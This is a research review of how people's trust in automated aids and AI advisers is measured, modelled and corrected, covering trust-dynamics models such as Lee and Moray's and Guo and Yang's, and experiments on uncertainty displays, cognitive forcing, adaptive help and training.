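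Benk and Sokol treat following a machine's advice as one of several strategies for handling uncertainty, alongside rules of thumb, routines and small reversible steps. They suggest that AI could help people choose a strategy, or work out their goals and alternatives, before it recommends any option. Researchers would then judge how well the process reflected the person's goals.

They also reply to the work on benchmarks, arguing that the framework of Guo and colleagues works only because the decision problem is already settled. They agree with Hullman and colleagues that many experiments are badly specified, but object that requiring known outcomes and costs excludes the decisions that matter most.

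Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and Hullman and colleagues accept that researchers can describe behaviour without a benchmark. They disagree only about whether anyone can call a decision bad when no benchmark exists. Hullman's team would allow this if researchers justified another standard as carefully as decision theorists have justified theirs. Benk and Sokol have not yet done so, because they offer no method for scoring a process. They also admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, although that reaction may just be hindsight, as with the patient who chose the best doctor.

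The standard for judging trust therefore depends on the system. When TCAS tells a crew to climb, the crew has few options, the system's record can be tested and nobody disputes how bad a collision would be, so it makes sense to ask how far the crew fell short of the best decision. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change careers may not know what they want until the conversation is over, and no one can yet quantify how much they should trust the answer.

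## Biases and mathematical models of how trust changes

When researchers can check a machine's record, they can also measure how closely people's trust follows it. An ideal observer would trust the machine more after each success and less after each failure, by an amount that depended only on what the event revealed about the machine. Studies of trust dynamics, or how trust changes from one encounter with a system to the next, find that people usually adjust their trust in the right direction, but that the size of the adjustment also depends on other factors.

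### The pasteurisation plant

An influential early model came from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated plant, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40 of the main experiment. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

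Lee and Moray turned this pattern into a time-series model, which predicts each rating from the one before it. In simplified form:

trust now = *a* × trust after the last trial + *b* × plant output − *c* × fault

Here *fault* is 1 if a fault occurred and 0 if not, and researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from people's ratings. The first term carries over earlier trust, so trust recovers gradually after a fault instead of jumping back.

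Because the equation is linear, a fault lowers predicted trust by the same amount whether it is the first or the fiftieth, and a run of faults can push the prediction below the bottom of the rating scale. The evidence behind the model was also limited to machines that rarely failed. Lee and Moray's operators met two faults in 50 trials. Manzey and colleagues found a similar steep fall in trust in 2012, with participants who met one or two failures among 20 successes.

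### How one success or failure moves trust

Yang's team studied aids that failed more often. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation and answered again. Then they learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

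The table shows the average change in trust from one trial to the next. The researchers left out two other combinations because they hardly ever occurred.

| Person's first answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
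| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Yang and colleagues tested for three biases by comparing rows that differ in only one respect. They report each difference as Cohen's *d*, which is measured in standard deviations.

Negativity bias is the tendency of failures to change trust more than successes do. When people were wrong both before and after the advice, wrong advice changed their trust more than correct advice did (*d* = 0.66). The difference was similar when they were right both times (*d* = 0.62).

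Outcome bias is judging a decision by how things turned out. For example, a clinical program wrongly clears two men of colon cancer risk. One insists on a colonoscopy anyway, which saves his life, while the other does not and develops cancer. The program made the same mistake with both men, but the second would probably trust it less. In the experiment, people who were right at first lost more trust if bad advice led them to a wrong final answer than if they ignored it (*d* = 0.36). Good advice did not earn significantly more trust when the final answer was right than when it was wrong.

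The contrast effect is a shift in judgement caused by comparison with something else, here the person's own answer. Correct advice raised trust more when the person had been wrong (*d* = 0.53). Incorrect advice lowered trust slightly more when the person had been right, but this difference was only marginally significant (*d* = 0.24, p = 0.07).

The aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of these changes in trust. After 40 trials, however, average trust was 57 with the 70% reliable aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. Trust apparently ended lower with less reliable aids because they caused more drops.

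### Whether the biases are mistakes

Even without bias, a person's trust can fall more after each failure than it rises after each success. If an aid is right 80% of the time, it succeeds four times for every failure, so each fall must be four times as large as each rise to keep trust steady. The ratio would be 2.3 with a 70% aid and 9 with a 90% aid. In Yang's experiment, falls were between 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as rises in the matched comparisons. An unbiased learner would show about the same ratio with an aid that was right three-quarters of the time. To show that people overreact to failures, researchers need a model that separates the weight people give an event from their level of trust when it happens.

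The contrast effect may also be partly reasonable, because identifying a picture the person got wrong is evidence that an aid can handle a hard case, and missing an easy one is evidence of a weakness.

Outcome bias is harder to defend, because ignoring bad advice does not make the advice any better. However, the experimenters could not assign people to follow or ignore the aid. People may have ignored it when they already trusted it less, so their trust could not fall as far.

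### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a model that separates weight from level. Each person carries two running totals, α for good experience and β for bad experience. A success adds a fixed weight *w*ₛ to α, and a failure adds a fixed weight *w*f to β. Predicted trust is

trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The model represents trust at each moment as a Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. The formula above gives the curve's average. The curve narrows as the totals grow, so the estimate of a person's trust becomes more precise with experience. The model describes each person with four numbers, the two starting totals and the two weights.

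If both weights were 1, this would be Bayes' rule for estimating an unknown success rate, which is how an ideal observer would learn. When people depart from this ideal, their weights are unequal.

A hypothetical user starts with totals of 2 and 2. Each success adds 1 to the first total, and each failure adds 3 to the second.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Four successes | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
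| One failure | 6 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Nine more successes | 15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Another failure | 15 | 8 | 0.65 |

One failure undoes about four-fifths of the trust built by four successes, and the user needs nine more successes to recover it. The second failure reduces trust by only half as much as the first, because the user now has more experience to weigh against it. Lee and Moray's linear equation cannot reproduce this pattern.

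Trust also settles. If a machine succeeds with a constant probability *r*, the user's trust approaches

long-run trust = *rw*ₛ ÷ (*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*f)

With equal weights this equals *r*, so trust ends up matching the machine's reliability. With the invented user's weights, trust settles at 0.75 for a machine that is right 90% of the time and at 0.57 for one that is right 80% of the time. On this model, someone who gives failures too much weight will under-trust every imperfect machine, and more experience will not close the gap.

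The formula also gives a rough test of negativity bias. If the final ratings in Yang's experiment had settled, and if a rating of 74 is equivalent to a probability of 0.74, a failure counted for between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. This bias would be milder than the raw falls and rises in trust suggest. Both assumptions are doubtful, since 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle and a trust rating has no fixed meaning as a probability.

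The model uses only totals, so it ignores the order of events. A machine that fails on its first three uses would end with the same trust as one that fails on its last three. The model therefore cannot represent first impressions or recent errors having more influence than other events.

### How well the model predicts new people

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had flown four simulated drones while looking for threats, with alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang estimated the typical range of the four numbers from 38 people, predicted the ratings of the remaining person, and repeated this for everyone. They gave the model the new person's first ten ratings and then one rating in every ten.

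Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for Optimo, a model by Xu and Dudek. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Optimo, which normally also uses people's behaviour, such as when they take over from the machine. Guo and Yang removed that input so that all three models used the same data.

The error grew slowly as ratings became rarer, from 0.059 with a rating every second trial to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Designers could therefore ask people to rate their trust only occasionally and still estimate it fairly well in between.

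A harder test would compare the model with the simplest possible rule, which assumes that trust has not changed since the person's last rating. The comparison left out this rule, which might also do well because most participants' trust settled after an unsteady start. All 39 people did the same task with the same kind of drones, so the result shows that the model transfers to new people, but not whether it transfers to new machines.

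The error was larger in a different task, described in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), in which 45 people searched 100 simulated houses. A drone, which planned around its estimate of their trust, advised them whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot was safe but slow. The model's typical error was 0.127, even though it received a rating after every five houses. Success was less clear-cut in this task, because the researchers counted advice as a success if following it would have brought the better immediate result, and a participant who cared more about speed than safety might have judged it differently.

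### Three types of people

The model fitted some people much better than others, so Guo and Yang sorted their participants using k-means clustering, which groups people with similar measurements. The measurements were each person's average trust, on a logarithmic scale that makes very low trust stand out, and the size of the model's error for that person. Of the three resulting groups, "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicted, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Bhat's team found the same three groups.

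The largest test is in Chung and Yang (2024), *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*. In each of 100 trials, 130 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for people in drone photographs, and they could see only one task at a time. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial. It was right between 62% and 70% of the time, less often than in the earlier studies.

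| | Near-Bayesian | Oscillating | Disbelieving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 14 | 25 |
| Average starting totals (α and β) | 232 and 128 | 3.8 and 3.5 | 72 and 335 |
| Weight of a success | 2.21 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Weight of a failure | 1.88 | 0.07 | 6.48 |
| Model's typical error | 0.057 | 0.243 | 0.064 |
| Trials in which they followed the detector without checking | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Average score (out of 1,500) | 1,082 | 1,087 | 963 |

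The near-Bayesian group, the largest, gave failures slightly less weight than successes. Even so, with the group's average totals, a failure would lower trust about 1.5 times as much as a success would raise it, because trust started at about 0.64 and had further to fall than to rise. The apparent negativity bias in this group may therefore result only from its starting level of trust. The extra weight on failures across the whole sample (2.57 against 1.64) came mainly from the disbelievers.

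The label "near-Bayesian" depends on how well the model fits a person, not on how close they come to the rational benchmark. Taken at face value, the group's averages imply that trust barely moved. A hundred trials with a detector that was right 66 times would raise it from 0.64 to 0.66. But a few people with very large starting totals may have distorted these averages.

The disbelievers looked at the photographs for themselves in 78% of trials. They spotted threats about as well as the others, counting both speed and accuracy, but the checking lowered their joystick scores. Their doubts were understandable, because in the least reliable condition 36 of the detector's 44 alarms were false. The proportions of the three types did not differ significantly between reliability levels, but with 130 people spread over five levels the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. The model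 also treats a false alarm and a missed threat as the same kind of failure, although Dixon's experiment showed that they affect people differently.

These three groups may be regions of a continuum rather than distinct kinds of people. K-means divides any set of points into as many groups as researchers request, and the researchers here chose three because further groups added little. The oscillators are partly defined by the model's failure to predict them, so they may have little else in common. The three studies also share a co-author and a method. Chung and Yang report that two other teams each found two types. One team divided people into "followers" and "preservers", and the other into "confident" and "skeptical".

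### Predicting a person's type from their traits

If a questionnaire could identify someone's type in advance, trainers could prepare disbelievers and oscillators differently. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics before the experiment, and seven differed significantly between the types. Disbelievers were more neurotic and expected less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect and belief in traditional gender roles.

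With 28 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would be significant by chance. Seven were, so some of the differences are probably real. But none of the seven would pass a threshold 28 times stricter, so it is hard to say which. The best-supported difference is that disbelievers had low expectations, which Bhat and colleagues also found. Their disbelievers were also less agreeable, but Chung and Yang's were not.

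Chung and Yang then built a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the seven characteristics, to predict each person's type. It was right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as labelling everyone near-Bayesian, since 91 of the 130 people were.

Unlike that rule, the tree found some unusual people. It identified 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators. However, the researchers had set aside only 26 people for testing, and no number of correct answers out of 26 gives an accuracy of 70.0%, whereas 91 out of 130 does. The figures therefore probably include people whose data had trained the tree, which would make it look better than it is. If so, the tree also mislabelled 36 of the 91 near-Bayesian people, and a trainer who used it would give special treatment to about as many ordinary users as unusual ones.

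### Learning what a machine's confidence is worth

Many systems state how confident they are, and users can learn to discount that confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, modelled this process with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched moving dots for a second and saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. They then guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but depending on the condition its confidence was accurate, too high, too low or reversed, so that it was higher when the AI was more likely to be wrong.

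In the model, people convert the stated confidence into a perceived chance that the AI is right:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

The log-odds of a probability *p* is log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%. A person's baseline trust is *b*, and *w* is how closely they attend to the confidence figure. After each trial, *b* and *w* both shift in proportion to the surprise, the difference between what happened and what the person expected.

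At first, participants took a stated confidence of 50% to mean that the AI was right about 65% of the time. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, they took it to mean about 13%. Their guesses with this AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. An ideal observer who knew how the AI set its confidence could have reached 97%.

The direction of the bias depended on the AI. With the overconfident AI, errors changed baseline trust faster than successes did (0.46 against 0.29). With the underconfident AI, successes changed it much faster (0.51 against 0.14). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the most informative events, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success. If so, negativity bias is not a fixed feature of human trust, and a model with constant weights for success and failure will not transfer from one machine to another.

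When the machine's confidence was reversed, 44% of people never did clearly better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Most people can learn that a machine exaggerates its confidence, but many struggle to learn that its confidence is reversed.

### A model of a single choice

Evidence-accumulation models describe what happens inside one decision, whereas the models so far describe change over many encounters. In these models, noisy evidence moves a marker between two boundaries, one for each option, and the person chooses an option when the marker reaches its boundary. The marker's starting point represents prior bias, the distance between the boundaries represents caution, and the drift rate represents how strongly the evidence favours one option.

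Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, applied this model to 102 Colombian university students. The students read 30 invented scenarios and used a slider to show whether they would rather consult a chatbot or a person. The evidence drifted towards the chatbot for factual questions (average rate −1.26) and towards the person for social ones (0.70). The starting point was 0.52, almost exactly neutral (0.5 means no bias), so the students did not seem to favour people or machines in general, and which they trusted depended on the kind of question.

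The researchers also found that drift rates correlated strongly with slider positions (*r* = 0.74), which they treat as support for the model. This support is weaker than it looks because both measures come from the same responses.

Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that quick, uncritical acceptance of AI on factual questions could explain why trust in it collapses after an error. Their experiment cannot test this because the students never saw either adviser answer a question, so they had no errors to react to. Their model describes initial trust for a given kind of question, and a model such as Guo and Yang's would be needed to describe how that trust then changes.

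### Whether rating trust changes it

Most of these models depend on people repeatedly rating their trust. If rating changes their trust, or if they stop taking the ratings seriously, the models describe trust in the experiment rather than in ordinary use.

When people rate an AI repeatedly, they do not seem to make a fresh judgement each time. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of the 7,200 trials, they did not change their estimate.

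The usual finding is that people learn too cautiously from experience, and on average these reports moved only about half a point for every point that an ideal learner would have moved. But among the reports that did change, the figure was 0.95 points. The average was low mainly because many reports did not change at all. Biswas and colleagues warn that this pattern is descriptive and does not prove that the people who moved were learning ideally.

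An unchanged report may mean that the person's belief did not change, that it changed too little for them to bother moving the slider, or that they were tired of answering. About 37% of reports changed in each of the first three trials of a task and 29% to 33% in later trials, which is consistent with both fatigue and settled beliefs. People who never changed a report ended further from the AI's true accuracy than the others did, by an average of 0.30 compared with 0.21.

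Models such as Guo and Yang's predict a small change in trust after every event. If people's actual ratings stay constant and then jump, a smooth curve can have a low average error and still misrepresent how any one person's trust changes.

Biswas and colleagues also tested how reliably they could identify the type of learner behind a series of ratings, by simulating series from known models and trying to recover which model had produced each one. They succeeded 60% of the time for simulated people who never update, 40% for those who respond differently to good and bad news, and 16% or less for several other types. Each series had only ten ratings, against 100 in Chung and Yang's study, so the three trust types in that study may be easier to recover, which the same test could check.

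In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 students supervised a simulated robot arm storing cargo on a space station and could move a trust slider whenever they liked. They moved it during only 556 of the 2,061 actions they watched, usually at the end of a group of four. When they did, they moved it by an average of 16 points up for a robot that was always right and 15 points down for one that was wrong half the time. Yang's participants, who had to rate every trial, moved theirs by only one to five points. People may wait to change their rating until they have seen enough to change their minds, as an evidence-accumulation model would predict.

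Neither experiment compared people who rated their trust with people who did not, so neither can show whether the act of rating changes trust. Frequent questions might, for example, draw attention to errors that people would otherwise overlook. Researchers could test whether rating has an effect by randomly assigning some participants to rate their trust on every trial and others only at the end, then comparing their final ratings and how they used the machine.

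### What the models imply for fluent language models

Guo and Yang assume that a machine either succeeds or fails, that the user finds out straight away, and that the machine's ability stays the same. Language models often break all three assumptions.

The most serious problem is that a fluent wrong answer can look just like a right one, so an error the user does not notice counts as a success. Suppose the invented user from the worked case relies on a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. If they noticed every error, their trust would settle at 0.57. If they noticed only one error in four, the chatbot would seem to be right 95% of the time and their trust would settle at 0.86. They would trust the chatbot too little in the first case and too much in the second, even though they learn in the same way in both.

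The experiment by Li and Steyvers raises a similar concern. They note that language models are particularly prone to overconfidence. Participants learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 trials, but they found out after each trial whether the AI had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may never find out whether its answer was right.

The model can also misclassify people whose trust rightly varies by task. Ana, the invented office worker, has good reason to trust her chatbot with letters and to doubt it on references. If she rated her overall trust after each use, her ratings would swing with the task, and the model would probably class her as an oscillator even though her trust was well judged. Separate totals for each kind of task would describe her better, but each total would rest on fewer observations.

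Developers also change language models after release, but the Beta model predicts that people adjust their trust more slowly as they gain experience. After 100 uses of a system that is right 90% of the time, the invented user's trust would be 0.74. If an update then cut the system's reliability to 50%, ten more uses with five failures would lower trust only to 0.67, though it would eventually settle at 0.25. Whether real users react this slowly to an obvious decline is unknown, because these experiments kept the machine's reliability constant.

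Conversation can also include events that are neither successes nor failures, such as corrections, which a model with only two weights cannot represent. According to *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), Han and Ko found in 2025 that noticeable errors cut trust sharply and that later corrections partly repaired it.

People can trust an AI before it has any record. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people invented predictions about how they would behave as investors, supposedly from an AI, a horoscope or a personality test. Typical participants rated the AI's validity at about 5.1 out of 7 when the predictions were favourable and 1.2 points lower when they were unfavourable. People who believed the horoscope also tended to believe the AI. The Beta model can represent this initial trust only in its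 starting totals, which it estimates from ratings but does not explain.

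## Whether correcting people's trust improves the team

If people's trust only loosely matches a machine's record, designers can try to correct it by changing what users see, the order in which they work, or the practice they get beforehand. Some remedies make people follow less advice, good and bad alike, which can reduce only reliance loss. Others help people tell good advice from bad, which reduces discrimination loss.

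Making people more cautious about all advice can still raise a team's score, but only if they give up little good advice in return. In the 100 decisions, the person and the machine disagree 40 times, and the machine is right in 25 of those cases. General caution therefore helps only if acceptance of bad advice falls at least 1.7 times as far, in percentage points, as acceptance of good advice (25 ÷ 15). Caution becomes harder to justify as machines improve. If the machine were right in 36 of the 40 cases, acceptance of bad advice would have to fall at least nine times as far as acceptance of good advice.

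### Showing uncertainty

Showing a machine's confidence in each answer should help users focus their doubts on the less certain ones, as the confidence labels could in the 100 decisions. This is harder with language models, because one answer can contain many claims, some much less certain than others.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared levels of detail for showing a language model's uncertainty. The study gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, with answers the model had written in advance, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading behind individual words, darker where the model's uncertainty was higher.

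| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the model was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the model was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised people's agreement with the model by about six percentage points, whether the model was right or wrong. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

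By contrast, participants who saw scores for reasoning steps searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group shown no uncertainty information, and clicked fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores instead of outside sources to judge the answer. Participants still searched about twice as often when the model was wrong (33.9%) as when it was right (15.7%), so they seem to have skipped mainly unnecessary searches. They were also less confident in their own answers, which is reasonable given that they were right about two-thirds of the time.

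The experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail because the displays used scores from different methods. The shading reflected how probable the model found each word, while the other displays used the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. A model can assign high probability to the words of a false claim. Villavicencio's team also kept overconfident scores, since such scores are often overconfident in practice, and a display cannot reveal an error that its score doesn't reflect.

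Richer displays had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. People followed 77.4% of correct advice in one condition, up from 67.8% in another, but they overrode 35.4% of wrong advice, down from 43.8%. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so following it more still produced more correct decisions.

### Disclaimers, highlights and hints

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways to correct people's reliance on advice from a language model. They asked 400 people two logic questions from a law school admission test and had them estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice and answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice equally common.

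A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a standing reminder to verify it, and a third saw highlights on words the model was unsure of. The fourth got a hint, an argument that supported an answer without stating it. The table shows the results for the logic questions. The last column applies each group's rates to the 40 disagreements in the 100 decisions, but only as an illustration, because the rates come from a different task.

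| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice resisted | Score in the 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 78 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 81 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 77 |
| Hint | 58% | 63% | 79 |

Highlights and hints significantly increased resistance to bad advice, but people seemed to accept good advice less often. With highlights, the invented user would lose more by rejecting good advice than they would gain by resisting bad advice. Only the reminder improved both resistance to bad advice and acceptance of good advice. Bo and colleagues measured the trade-off by dividing the share of good advice accepted by the share of bad advice accepted, and the reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

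The reminder's success may be due to chance. Bo's team compared each remedy with plain advice on the logic questions and, for the beans, under three definitions of reliance. Only one of these 12 comparisons, the reminder's, showed a significant improvement in the ratio. No remedy significantly improved accuracy on either task. People answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after advice, but they would have reached 62.1% by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the advice.

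The remedies also did not make people doubt their wrong decisions. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had chosen well.

### Making people answer first

People who see a machine's answer before thinking about a problem tend to start from it and look less hard for alternatives, which psychologists call anchoring. Making them commit to their own answer first should prevent this. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick acceptance so that people reason for themselves. Medicine and aviation used them long before AI advice, for example by making doctors name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

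People who answer before seeing an AI's advice may keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), people looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI that was better at the task than they were. Those who saw its findings straight away agreed with it most, including when it was wrong, so their diagnoses improved only slightly. Those who made a provisional diagnosis first rarely changed it when the AI disagreed. Answering first also did not help people choose when to rely on the AI in the re-arrest predictions that Guo's team reanalysed.

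Whether people see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own may matter less when the software helps them compare the two. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial of 70 clinicians in which clinicians and an AI each assessed the same cases, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. According to a summary of the trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first were 85% accurate and those who gave their own first were 82% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

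Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, and showing the AI's uncertainty among those that had no effect. But their review cites only one study each for forcing and uncertainty. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric judgements of violence risk. The methods did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

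### Adapting the help to who is likelier to be right

A machine's low-confidence answer is still worth following if the user would probably do worse. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore estimated how likely the user and the machine each were to be right on each case. Participants predicted whether people described in short profiles earned more than $50,000 a year. They first judged 20 profiles alone. The software inferred rules that seemed to explain their choices, such as a rule about education or age, and participants corrected the rules. To estimate a participant's chance of being right on a new profile, the software applied their rules to similar cases with known answers and counted how often the rules were right.

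Participants then judged 20 more profiles with one of four kinds of help, or with none. The AI was right 70% of the time.

| Help | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The profile only | 72.1% |
| AI confidence | The AI's prediction and its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates | The prediction and each party's estimated chance of being right | 75.8% |
| Adaptive order | The prediction at once if the AI was likelier to be right, otherwise after their own answer | 76.7% |
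| Adaptive advice | An explanation every time, but the prediction only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The gains came from cases where the AI was wrong. Participants with adaptive help followed its wrong predictions less often than those who saw only its confidence, but there was no significant difference in how often the two groups followed its correct predictions. Of all the remedies here, this one has the best evidence that people were separating good advice from bad rather than just following less of it.

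The evidence is still modest. Only the adaptive order was significantly better than AI confidence (p = 0.03), and people using it got about one more answer right out of 20. Of the 293 people who finished, 289 passed the attention checks, fewer than 60 in each group. With the design that withheld the AI's prediction, participants did worse than those with the other two adaptive designs when the AI was right but the software judged the person likelier to be. The method also needs a stock of similar cases with known answers, and each user must make unaided decisions and revise a set of rules before the help begins. That might suit a bank clerk who judges loans every day, but not someone asking a chatbot an unusual question.

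### Warnings when trust and reliability drift apart

Another approach is to monitor trust during use and step in only when it goes wrong. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this. It keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1, one of the user's trust and one of the machine's trustworthiness, and subtracts:

gap = estimated human trust − estimated machine trustworthiness

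The system treats the user as over-trusting if the gap is above a threshold, and as under-trusting if it is below the negative of that threshold. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, because they wanted to react sooner where they judged the risk to be higher. An over-trusting user sees the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." An under-trusting user sees a message that the system generally performs well. The chatbot may also receive a hidden instruction to explain or correct its answer.

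The result depends on how the two estimates are made. The estimate of human trust starts from a questionnaire. After each answer, the system updates it, giving about 85% of the weight to whether the user accepted the answer and the rest to four ratings, including the answer's reliability and the user's self-confidence. So someone who accepts an answer because it is plainly correct, or because they are in a hurry, appears to trust the system more.

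The estimate of the machine's trustworthiness starts at 0.925, the model's score on MMLU, a general exam for language models. It then changes only when a researcher, hidden from the participant, records something good or bad about the system and how serious it is. The software divides the evidence into shares for, against and undecided, and the estimate is the share in favour plus half the undecided share. Ding's team chose how to convert events to numbers by judgement and has not tested the conversion independently. The estimate therefore reflects a researcher's opinion of each event and does not measure how often the answers were right.

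One participant with no legal background, working on a legal task, shows how the gap moves.

| Step | Event | Human trust | Machine trustworthiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Researcher introduces a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | User's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Researcher introduces another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | User reacts | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
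| 8 | Chatbot corrects its answer | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |

The system classed this user as under-trusting before the conversation began, because it compared a questionnaire answer with an exam score. It classed all 15 participants this way. The gap at step 5 is large partly because the researcher recorded the flaw before the user had seen the answer that contained it.

The gap exceeded the threshold in 103 of the 144 recorded steps, so the system signalled a problem 72% of the time. The legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the fewest signals (64% of steps), because the gaps there were smaller. A fixed threshold means little when neither estimate's scale is tied to anything outside the system.

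Warnings alone rarely changed over-trusting users' estimated trust, which stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. Corrections narrowed the gap between the user's estimated trust and the machine's estimated trustworthiness in all six cases of over-trust. They did so by raising the machine's estimate, because researchers count a correction as evidence in its favour. The user's trust also rose in three of the six cases. Correcting the answer is sensible, but it improves the machine without teaching the user to judge it.

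Ding and colleagues present the system as a testbed and do not claim that it improves trust. They chose when to intervene, often after trust had fallen, so they cannot separate the effect of an intervention from the effect of whatever prompted it. They propose that the next version collect evidence about the machine automatically, start from its performance on the task at hand, and vary the interventions at random.

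### Practice that includes failures

Training that includes a machine's typical errors is meant to stop people from assuming it is always right, so that they keep checking it and know what to look for. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, which found that feedback about a system's limitations and kinds of error helped people avoid both over-reliance and disuse.

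The danger of practising only on successes is better documented. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No group saw errors in the first ten, so the experiment cannot show how much seeing errors during practice would have helped.

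Failures can also teach people to reject good advice. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, had 28 people direct simulated drones to find tornado survivors. In each 12-minute mission, the system's suggested flight paths alternated between good and poor every three minutes. Poor paths might lead out of the search area or through smoke. Participants rejected an average of 2.68 good suggestions over the whole mission when it began with poor ones, compared with 2.05 when it began with good ones. A training course that opened with a run of failures might have the same effect, so training should probably include failures about as often, and in the same situations, as they occur in real use.

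The study measured trust but, despite its title, did not try to correct it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the missions. Their ratings were related to how they handled suggestions, but had no meaningful correlation with how well the missions went. Receiving poor suggestions at first did not change how many survivors they found either. If trust did not affect the results, correcting it would not have improved them.

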